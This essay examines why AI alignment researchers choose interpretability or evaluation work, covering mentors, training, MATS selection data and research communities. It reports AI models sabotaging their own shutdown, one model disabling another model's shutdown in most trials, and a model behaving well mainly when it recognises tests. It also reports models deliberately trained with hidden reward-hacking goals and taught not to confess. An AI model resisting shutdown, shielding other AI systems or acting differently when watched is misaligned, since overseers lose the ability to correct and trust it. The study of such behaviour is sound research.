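# Non-evidential influences on the choice between interpretability and evaluation work in AI alignment

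## The two research programmes and why evidence does not settle the choice

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Most experimental work in the field now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Researchers study these models in two broad ways. Interpretability work explains or monitors a model through its internal activations and weights, the numbers it computes with. Evaluation work measures what a model can do or tends to do from its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. Researchers also call these the mechanistic and behavioural programmes.

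A researcher who wants to reduce the risk from AI usually has to put most of her working years into either interpretability or evaluation. The results so far do not show which will do more for safety, so something else has to decide it. Possible influences include what she studied, who supervised her, what reviewers accept, which models she can access, what funders pay for, and what the companies that train the most capable models need before they can release one. How much these influences matter depends on how open the evidence leaves the choice, and that depends on what each programme does and how it has fared recently.

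### Looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network defined by a huge set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the network predicts text well. When the model processes a prompt, it passes the text through many layers of simple units called neurons, whose values are the model's activations. Anyone with white-box access, meaning the ability to read and alter weights and activations, can print all of these values, but printing them doesn't show what they mean, since no engineer chose them.

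The simplest tool for finding out is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property, such as deception. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for laypeople, calls it "the dumbest possible technique" and explains it with a model of three neurons. The researcher prompts the model with text about cats in many contexts, averages the activations and gets, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average defines a direction in a three-dimensional space, and if the activations on some new text lie far along it, the text probably has to do with cats. The same direction can serve as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs to make the output more about cats, or subtract to make it less so.

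A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for, so researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get around that limit. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. SAEs are based on the idea that combinations of neurons represent concepts. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

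If all this worked perfectly, it would make AI much safer. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines developers who can switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deceiving, know exactly why it did something strange, and constantly monitor its internal activity in deployment. Methods that fall well short of this would still be useful, because a model that has learned to write reassuring answers has not necessarily learned to hide the computation behind them.

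The programme fails when an explanation is wrong or leaves out the part that matters. By Astral Codex Ten's account, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text unrelated to religion. SAEs have also disappointed on several practical tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* attributes the problem to size. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so compressing them into a paragraph that a human can understand loses the edge cases, which matter most for safety. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists study harder objects without being discouraged.

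### Testing what a model does

An evaluator needs only black-box access, the ability to send a model queries and read what comes back. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can find the flaw in a piece of software. Others measure propensity, which is what the model does when it has an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Evaluators often use honeypots, which are staged temptations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of that model, describes one in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that a compliance scan may expose its own misconduct, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a log entry. Evaluators also read the chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering, for clues about why it acted as it did.

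Evaluation measures the behaviour people worry about. It works on models whose internals nobody understands, and it produces results in time for a release decision. Potts, who works on interpretability, concedes that the safety gains up to 2025 seem to have come mostly from behavioural testing, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a particular circuit or set of weights.

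No set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model's chain of thought may omit what determined its answer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make its behaviour in tests unrepresentative. As models get better at recognising tests, a test that finds no problems becomes weaker evidence that none exist.

### A steering vector and a reworded prompt

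Evaluation awareness made part of the 2025 safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 hard to interpret. The model misbehaved on none of Anthropic's 100 honeypot prompts, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. It may therefore behave well in general, or only when it suspects it is being tested.

Anthropic's researchers tried to tell these apart by weakening the suspicion. They collected directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. Some were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". They computed others by subtracting the activations on a sentence that called the scenario real from those on a sentence that called it fictional. Then they steered the model away from each direction in turn. Every vector reduced the remarks about testing, and some brought misconduct back, at a rate of 8 or 9% for the strongest. As a control,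 they steered with the same strength along ten random SAE features. The model still misbehaved on none of the prompts, which makes it unlikely that the misconduct came merely from steering disrupting the model.

Summarising this result as a rise from 0% to about 8% is accurate but makes the method look more effective than it was. Most of the vectors gave rates between 0 and 5%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without steering. In a test about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate from zero to a few per cent, or one to a few trials out of 50; in a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good conduct depended partly on its noticing tests, but also that the model was fairly well aligned in its own right. Even so, the steering experiment resolved a question that the honeypots had left open, and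 Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. It also asked for more realistic evaluations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same problem. In a passage from the model's card that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic declined to publish full results for three types of extreme scenario (blackmail, attempted murder, and framing someone for financial crimes). The model had recognised them as tests so often that the company did not trust the numbers.

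An investigation at Google DeepMind leaves the opposite impression. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI agents, had reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. In its test, a model working through maths problems on a computer learns that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down, and sometimes it disables the shutdown script. This can look like a survival instinct. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated whether it was one and reached an answer without examining the model's internals.

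The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to allow itself to be shut down, but did not make clear whether this took priority over the user's request to finish some maths. The model complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. The team read its chain of thought and found that whenever it failed to comply, it was looking for a way to finish the maths, or at least to save its progress. When they reworded the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. They then told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it again complied in all 1,000. The reworded prompts also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Reading the chain of thought and rewording the prompt are among the simplest methods available, and here they were enough to explain the model's behaviour.

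It is less clear whether this explanation applies elsewhere. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. The wording and placement of instructions also affected the results there. The models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where one would expect it to carry more weight. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model, with which it had a history of positive interactions, in 99.7% of trials. Those prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task. So the DeepMind finding holds for one environment, and other environments need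 their own explanation.

People also disagree about what the Gemini result means, and more runs would not settle the disagreement. One critic commented under DeepMind's post that a model which reasons "I cannot finish if I am switched off" is doing just what people who fear power-seeking AI have long predicted, and that a clearer prompt only overrides this reasoning in the case at hand. A defender of the result answered that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general drive to survive, and that the data give no extra support for such a drive.

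### Auditing games

Individual cases can be chosen to favour either side, so researchers have tried to compare the two kinds of tool on the same problem. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden reward-hacking objective, which was to get a high score from the program that graded it in training, whether or not its answers were good. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

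This result does not show that white-box access made the difference, because the winners also had the training data, and searching training data for oddities is not interpretability. One game with four teams cannot separate the two advantages. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another game from 2025 in which black-box access again fell short, this time for identifying models that underperform on purpose. It also notes that such games are hard to repeat, because human auditors are scarce and nobody can play again once they know the answer.

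AI agents can repeat an audit as often as one likes. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools took on the same challenge as the human teams and uncovered the hidden goal. AuditBench works on a larger scale. Its main suite consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery, made-up citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours using either sample conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

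With ordinary chat alone, the agent's guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box ones in which a helper model writes many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when the target had to continue raw text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its reply. Every white-box tool did worse than these. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools together raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made hardly any difference on the conversation-trained counterparts, and they lowered success by between three and four points on models with the tougher training. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued those false leads.

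Interpretability tools helped in some cases that the averages obscure. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features related to governance and regulation, which gave the agent topics to ask about. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools.

The benchmark measures how well a tool works when a particular agent uses it, which matters for any decision to close an interpretability team on this evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE found features about the input format of programming competitions, which is close to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A better investigator might have followed the lead. On the hardest targets, conversation-trained models with the tougher training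 against confession, nine of twelve tools did worse than plain chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Neither programme did well on these models, which are arguably the most like the ones people fear.

Other tests from 2026 suggest that results depend heavily on how much the target model reveals about itself. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark that varies whether a model explains its own behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all, and it gives black-box and white-box methods the same budget and the same transcript. When the explanations are truthful, prompting the model works at least as well as every white-box method. This is unsurprising, and it leaves open the cases people want white-box tools for, where the model gives no explanation or a misleading one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a test model voices its planted bias and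 how often a black-box audit succeeds. Whoever builds the test models therefore partly determines which tools look good.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used no planted flaws. Their pipeline looks for unexpected behaviour that arises naturally, edits the prompt, and records whether the behaviour changes. Agents then have to predict the results. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that had only read the transcript. The paper version of *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) justifies studying natural behaviour on the grounds that nobody knows whether a tool that helps to find implanted quirks also helps with natural ones. The agents' failure to benefit from the activation tools is probably the most awkward result for interpretability in the group, since the usual objection that the test models are artificial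 does not apply.

### Goodfire's claim about neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the most hopeful news for interpretability in years. It addresses the old puzzle of why single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, which Cammarata had helped establish, was superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. SAEs exist largely to separate them.

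Cammarata now thinks the field misread its evidence. The cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Where a neuron does have several meanings, Cammarata argues, most of them developed from one another. One language neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

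From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can respond. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these estimates in a commentary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL while at OpenAI in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of that model's neurons.

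An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called the work perhaps a major moment in scientific history. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and thought that the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also doubts that labelled neurons amount to a guarantee, because a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Mowshowitz, who considers the essay a real advance, points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The essay was also published before its technical companion paper.

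If the claim holds up, it would be strong evidence of how tractable the mechanistic programme is, but much weaker evidence of what the programme can do for safety at present. Cammarata thinks "deception" will turn out to consist of many smaller mechanisms, which will be easier to find once most of the network has labels. That is a reason for hope, but no one has yet used this approach to catch a model lying.

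### Why the results leave the choice open

A researcher could accept every number above and still choose either programme, because the numbers describe existing models and her choice depends on what future models will be like. Researchers in both programmes want to be ready for systems more capable than today's, possibly including some that hide their aims. They cannot yet test for safety in those systems directly, so they work on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for that goal. Finding a planted habit of flattery in Llama is a proxy for finding a real hidden aim in some later system, and how good a proxy it is depends on what that system will be like. If future models go on reasoning honestly in plain text, the Gemini case is the normal one, and interpretability is a lot of work to learn what researchers could have read in that text. If future models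 get better at spotting tests and worse at explaining themselves, cases like the Sonnet audit will become more common.

Potts holds something like both views. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely for now on large teams that try to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, to prepare for when behavioural tests start to break down, as he thinks they inevitably will. This is a sensible way to split a budget, but it does not tell someone choosing a career which of the two to work on.

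The programmes also measure success differently. Goodfire counts neurons with one main function, AuditBench counts correct guesses about planted behaviours, and Anthropic counts misaligned actions in honeypot tests. These measures can't be converted into one another. Someone who believes that only real understanding will protect us from much more capable systems can therefore dismiss a poor result in an auditing game, and someone who cares about next month's release can dismiss a catalogue of neurons.

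Credit is also hard to assign because each programme borrows the other's tools. In the Sonnet audit, evaluators built the honeypots, the model's own written remarks prompted concern, the experiment used a steering vector, and the result was a rate of misconduct. An interpretability team carried out the Gemini inquiry using only behavioural methods. In AuditBench, the agent got a topic from the SAE and confirmed it by chatting with the model. Which programme deserves the credit in each case depends on how one defines the boundary between them, and two prominent interpretability teams have since redefined it for themselves.

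### What counts as a non-evidential influence

Because the evidence leaves the choice open, other causes can influence it. A non-evidential influence is a cause of a researcher's choice that would act in the same way whether or not the chosen programme were the better one. For example, a student might work on probes because the only supervisor with a free place works on them. That place would have been free even if probes were useless. By contrast, a student who turns to steering after reading about the Sonnet audit is influenced by evidence. If the ten random features had brought back as much misconduct as the chosen vectors did, the report would have read differently and she might have chosen other work.

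A choice shaped by a non-evidential influence can still be right. The student who took the free place may have landed in the better programme by luck, but an onlooker cannot infer from her presence there which programme is better.

Comparative advantage is hard to classify. A researcher with years of practice in analysing high-dimensional data may do more good in interpretability than in evaluation, even if evaluation is the more valuable programme in general. That is a sound reason to choose interpretability, since she ought to compare the good she herself can do in each. "The better one" in the definition therefore has to mean the better one for that person to work in. But the same background also inclines her towards interpretability through habit, pride and old friendships, which do not add to what she contributes.

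One way to test whether comparative advantage explains a researcher's choice of interpretability is to ask what would change her mind. Suppose she gets twice as much done in interpretability as she would in evaluation. If she came to believe that a given amount of evaluation work was worth three times as much for safety as the same amount of interpretability work, she ought to move, because her work in evaluation would be worth 1.5 times as much. If she stays anyway, she has some reason other than comparative advantage.

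### An invented example with numbers

A toy model shows why the same influence can matter a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another. Let E stand for how strongly the evidence favours interpretability for a given researcher, with comparative advantage counted in. Let N stand for the sum of all other pulls in that direction. Negative values favour evaluation. The probability that she chooses interpretability is

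P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E + N)))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, large positive sums give probabilities near 1, and large negative sums give probabilities near 0. The values that follow are invented, and nobody has measured E or N for real researchers.

When the evidence for interpretability is weak (E = 0.2), the probability P of choosing it is 0.31 if the other influences run against it (N = −1) and 0.77 if they favour it (N = +1). This change in N takes someone from choosing evaluation about two times in three to choosing interpretability about three times in four, though she has learned nothing new about either. When the evidence is strong (E = 3), the same change in N raises P only from 0.88 to 0.98.

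This is because E + N is the logarithm of the odds, so raising N by 2 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, however strong the evidence is. When the evidence is weak, the odds rise from 0.45 to 3.3, which takes them past even. When it is strong, they rise from 7.4 to about 55, but the choice was already in little doubt. A small change in N moves P by about a quarter of that change near even odds, and by about a twentieth of it at P = 0.95.

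E and N are less separate in practice than in the model, because a programme that attracts more people and computing power also produces more results. Today's non-evidential pulls therefore affect later evidence. We also cannot infer the causes from the share of researchers in each programme. If 77 out of 100 work on interpretability, the evidence could be weak and the pull strong (E = 0.2, N = 1), or the evidence could be fairly good with no pull at all (E = 1.2, N = 0).

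### Why such influences are hard to measure

Real data have the same ambiguity, and they are also distorted by self-selection. The obvious way to measure an influence is to compare people who were exposed to it with people who were not, such as former students of interpretability groups and of evaluation groups. But people choose their training and employers partly because of what they already want to study. In a hypothetical set of 200 students, half are set on interpretability and half on evaluation, and none will ever change their minds. Nine in ten join a group that suits them, and the rest have to take a place in the other kind. Later, 90 of the 100 people who trained in interpretability groups do interpretability, compared with 10 of the 100 who trained in evaluation groups. This 80-point gap appears even though the groups had no influence on what anyone chose to study.

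Asking researchers why they chose their work has limited value. They will say they find their lab's work important whether they joined because they admired it or came to admire it because they joined. Both groups may be sincere, and those in the second may no longer remember that they once had other plans.

Better evidence would come from cases in which chance or an outsider determined which researchers were exposed to an influence. For example, a supervisor might leave halfway through a student's doctorate, a funder might close a programme for its own reasons, or a company might release the weights of a model that outsiders could previously only query. Records of what students wanted to study before they joined any research group would also help, because one could then distinguish students who changed direction from those who had always intended to do the work they ended up doing.

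## Disciplinary training, mentors and research communities

Most people come to alignment research after years in another field, and that background influences their choice between interpretability and evaluation even before they have read a result from either. Suppose two newcomers hear about a model that passes its programming tests by cheating. One has a physics degree and wants to know what happens inside the model when it cheats. The other has worked in computer security and wants to know how else it could cheat, and whether the tests would catch it. Both questions are good, but the newcomers didn't arrive at them by comparing the two kinds of research.

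### How a degree leads to a research programme

The physicist already knows linear algebra, so she can learn to train a probe in an afternoon, but she would have to learn a lot of software engineering before she could build a realistic test environment for an AI agent. The security engineer already knows the software engineering but would have to learn the linear algebra. If each chooses the work that requires less new training, after a year she will have produced more than she would have in the other programme. Switching will also mean losing more skill, time and reputation than it would have at the start.

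Both also need someone to supervise them. Mentors can most easily judge skills they have themselves, so a mathematician has a better chance with a mathematical mentor. The mentor then influences what she works on, whom she meets and what her references say. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers for about three months, is one of the main places to find a mentor. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 106 alumni analysed credited the programme with improving their skills, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to answer and probably did better than average. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme, so choosing a mentor also partly determines who someone's future colleagues will be.

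Training also affects what people accept as an explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) connects mechanistic interpretability with a kind of explanation common in neuroscience and medicine, in which researchers explain something by finding its parts and showing how they produce it together. Experimental psychologists are used to explaining behaviour without examining the brain. They change one thing about the situation, keep the rest fixed and see what the subject does. By that standard, Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown when it reworded the prompt and the resistance disappeared. A neuroscientist might say that the team still had to find the mechanism behind the behaviour, having only established when it occurs.

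The same goes for evaluation awareness. Psychologists have long worried about demand characteristics, the clues that let human subjects guess what an experiment is about, so they see a model that recognises tests as a familiar problem that calls for better tests, whereas a physicist may see it as a reason to stop relying on behaviour. In the toy model above, training therefore changes both N, the non-evidential pulls, and how strong the evidence E looks to the person judging it.

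### Where researchers come from

There seem to be no public figures on the academic backgrounds of interpretability and evaluation researchers. People usually describe interpretability as drawing on physics, mathematics, neuroscience and natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with human language), and evaluation as drawing on software engineering, security, psychology and policy. This description rests mostly on anecdote and on what mentors ask for. *Applying to MATS* lists mathematics, physics, policy research and security studies among the backgrounds of successful fellows, but does not separate interpretability fellows from evaluation fellows.

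The skills mentors ask for are consistent with this pattern. On MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks mechanistically, asks for a strong mathematical background. One mentor in AI control, which tries to prevent harm from models even if they have bad aims, asks for solid Python skills. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* invites policy professionals, particularly those who know about national security, cybersecurity, biosecurity or nuclear policy, though some of them will do policy research rather than evaluation. There is even less evidence about psychologists and specialists in measurement, who study whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

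The best numbers come from *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applications that is not on the programme's own website. A stream is one mentor or a small group of mentors with a research agenda. The analysis covers 34 streams that do experimental work, grouped by subject. For each subject, it identifies which of an applicant's scores predict that at least one stream will put her on its ranked list of candidates. The last three columns give the weight of each score.

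| Kind of stream | Streams | Applicants | Ranked | Mathematics | Software engineering | Soft skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) | +1.16 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.43 |
| AI control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) | +0.15 | +0.49 | +0.46 |

The weights are changes in log odds. An applicant who is one standard deviation better at mathematics than an otherwise equal applicant has about 3.2 times the odds of making an interpretability list (e to the power 1.16) and about 0.9 times the odds of making a capability-evaluation list. Software engineering has the largest weight in control. One would expect these results if mentors look for people like themselves, or if the work needs different skills.

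The figures are rough. The interpretability row is based on at most 41 successful applicants, and the analysis gives no margins of error for the weights. According to its commentary, control streams weigh mathematics strongly against applicants, but the weight in its table is small and positive. The analysis also leaves out the stream of Neel Nanda, one of the best-known mentors in interpretability, who runs a separate selection process. It counts one stream as both interpretability and control, and control does not belong wholly to either interpretability or evaluation, since its monitors may use a model's outputs or its activations.

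Even so, interpretability's share of the work at MATS has probably shrunk. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations featured interpretability research. In summer 2026, interpretability accounted for 8 of the 34 streams, or just under a quarter. These figures don't show that its share halved, because one counts presentations and the other counts streams, and including Nanda's fellows would raise the later figure. But a newcomer in 2026 found more mentors outside interpretability than in it, which was much less clearly true two years earlier.

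About 2,200 people applied, but only about 600 on the experimental track reached the stage where applicants choose streams. The three rows of the table add up to 1,930, so many people must have applied to more than one kind of stream, which MATS allows without limit. These applicants had not yet settled on one programme, and which one they joined depended partly on which mentor wanted them.

It is unclear whether the mathematics that interpretability mentors select for makes their fellows better at the work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people wrongly think they need a mathematics degree to enter the field, and that he has mostly used linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and optimisation. He thinks fluent reasoning about abstract ideas does help, but that people can acquire it in many subjects. High scores in mathematics may be a sign of that fluency, and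 may also indicate that a candidate shares the mentor's taste.

MATS has already used one selection test of doubtful value. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the same unsigned analysis, reports that across three cohorts a coding test predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of their work. The weak correlation is partly to be expected, because mentors rate only the people who got in, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. Nobody has published the same check for mathematics in interpretability streams.

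These records could also show whether mentors influence what their mentees go on to work on. Among people who applied to both kinds of stream, one could compare what those who just made an interpretability mentor's list and those who just missed it are working on three years later. The two groups would have had similar interests at the start, so a difference between them would be hard to attribute to self-selection.

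### Two communities that studied the same models

Interpretability offers an example of how a research community shapes its members' work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two groups that came to study the internals of language models with much the same tools but barely read each other's work.

The older group came from natural language processing. From about 2016, its members looked for grammar in the activations of neural networks, often with probes. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for interpretability and analysis.

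The younger group began by studying image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, small networks of connected components that carry out a task, from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image model's answer. The distinction made sense in image research, where saliency maps were the usual method and faced growing criticism. In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, published their first work on language models. Other researchers were already training probes, studying single neurons and intervening on activations in these models, so the term no longer identified a new method.

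By Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, the newcomers did bring a different culture. Many came from outside natural language processing, and some from outside machine learning, often because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many in the older group did not know this was happening. When the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, the older group complained publicly that they were reinventing existing tools.

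Not knowing the older literature could lead to mistakes. By 2019 researchers in natural language processing had found that a badly designed probing experiment can appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they had developed baselines to guard against this. Someone who entered the field through the forums could train a probe, get a high score and never learn that she needed to compare it with a baseline.

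The boundary between the groups also depended more on people than on techniques. Nanda's 2022 guide to the field classed activation patching as mechanistic. This technique copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which part changes the answer. The guide credited the technique to ROME, a paper on editing the facts a model has learned, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. One language researcher remarked that the difference seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

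In Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, two groups with different training and hardly any contact ended up using many of the same methods, which suggests that the models and the available mathematics limited what anyone could usefully try. Membership in a group affected researchers' methods less than it affected what they had read, which controls they knew about and which problem they took up next. The older group still makes more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. The younger group often takes its topics from Anthropic's work. For example, Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023 led to a flurry of follow-up papers.

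Both authors belong to the older group and rely partly on complaints their colleagues posted on social media. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' background and contacts, so the split can't serve as independent evidence that contacts matter. Everyone in their history was already doing interpretability. Choosing between interpretability and evaluation involves larger differences in skill, so training may well matter more in that choice.

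Since then, many in the older group have started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the students and money the term had attracted. Researchers who adopt the label have not necessarily changed their work, so the rising number of "mechanistic" researchers overstates how many have switched to mechanistic work. Counting papers, on the other hand, can understate the amount of research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched the Web of Science database for mechanistic interpretability together with machine learning, but much of the research had appeared on blogs and forums, and some researchers did not use the term.

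### The taste for elaborate methods

Besides skills and contacts, researchers often mention to each other that some work is more fun. Nanda has a mathematics background and likes complex, elegant ideas, and he says that many others in interpretability share this taste. He calls the field "an enormous nerd snipe", meaning a problem that clever people can't leave alone. Part of its appeal is the prospect of understanding strange minds that nobody designed. One result that inspired him was his own discovery that a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, had learned to do it with Fourier transforms and trigonometry. Evaluation data, such as a spreadsheet of refusal rates, seems less likely to inspire a mathematician in this way.

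His team at Google DeepMind has since admitted to a strong bias towards "fancy" techniques, and believes this often leads to poor decisions. It also expects curiosity-driven basic science to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. Since the team includes itself in this criticism, the admission is decent evidence that the bias exists. It is poor evidence of how large the bias is, because the team says that is hard to judge, and because it had just changed its approach and people who change course tend to be hard on their former habits.

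Taste affects which questions people ask about a result as well as which projects they start. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified a sparse autoencoder feature for it. Nanda has met many people who were excited by the model and very few who asked whether a written instruction would have had the same effect. He suspects the effect would not have been quite the same, but an evaluator would probably have wanted to try an instruction first.

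There is a good case for letting people follow their enthusiasm. Nanda thinks he would be much less effective in another field, because he needs short feedback loops and finds the problems in interpretability beautiful. His team agrees that people often get much more done when they are excited about the work. To that extent, taste is part of comparative advantage, and a researcher should count it. Potts goes further and likes that the thrill of discovery often takes priority over practical applications in interpretability. He is also reluctant to tell anyone that a topic is a dead end, because neural networks and text generation were both backwaters before they came to dominate AI.

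Enthusiasm for interpretability also brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of safety research. Nanda thinks he may be one of them. Such people add to the field without taking researchers away from evaluation.

Enjoyment can't decide the choice for someone who would enjoy either programme once she had started. Nanda advises people who are more or less indifferent to choose a less crowded area than interpretability. It is also hard to know in advance what one would enjoy. He has noticed that newcomers often learn only about interpretability, perhaps because it has better teaching materials than newer areas, and conclude that it is wonderful. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of personal fit because they have not compared interpretability with other areas. He recommends trying several.

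### Deference to Chris Olah

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the AI Frontiers article against mechanistic interpretability, attributes interpretability's years of dominance to deference rather than taste. In his view, the alignment community has a "genius worship culture" and deferred to Olah, whom he describes as a close friend of the community's inner circle. He thinks the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. This is consistent with his 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety, which left out interpretability.

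Olah certainly had prestige. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes him as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening the black box. Nanda entered the field after seeing Olah's work on image models and later worked for him at Anthropic. But people would also have followed Olah if his results were good, and the results were what impressed Nanda. Deference to someone with a strong record is partly a response to evidence. Prestige was a non-evidential influence only if people gave Olah's programme more weight than they would have given the same results from a stranger.

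The history of sparse autoencoders comes close to a test of this. Researchers in language processing had worked on sparse encodings since at least 2018. In 2021 a paper whose senior author was Yann LeCun, one of the most famous people in AI, applied similar ideas to language models, but according to Nanda, LeCun's company did not pursue them. The method became popular in 2023, when Anthropic's interpretability team and a group at MATS published on it at the same time. Evidently it took work from inside the community, rather than general fame, to start a craze. This fits Hendrycks's suspicion fairly well, though it points to the community as a whole more than to Olah. But the 2023 papers may also have been more convincing, and by then far more people were looking for projects involving language models.

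Some of Hendrycks's critics reply that a few people in any science achieve far more than the rest, so it makes sense to watch their work closely. Others doubt that worship of Olah is needed to explain why people chose interpretability, since the alternatives looked unpromising or were poorly explained. Nanda leans towards the second view. He thinks most safety researchers are bad at marketing, and that AI control, for example, could have attracted many more people if its advocates had presented it as a contest of wits with a scheming machine.

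Nanda does agree that the founders had a lasting influence on the field. He says that when it began, a few small groups were trying to understand networks neuron by neuron, while many outsiders doubted that anyone could learn anything from a model's internals. Later members inherited a preference for that close-up view and neglected other approaches, including simply reading what a model writes. Such a bias can persist without any worship of the founders, because newcomers learn it as the normal way to do the work.

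### Evidence from life scientists and mathematicians

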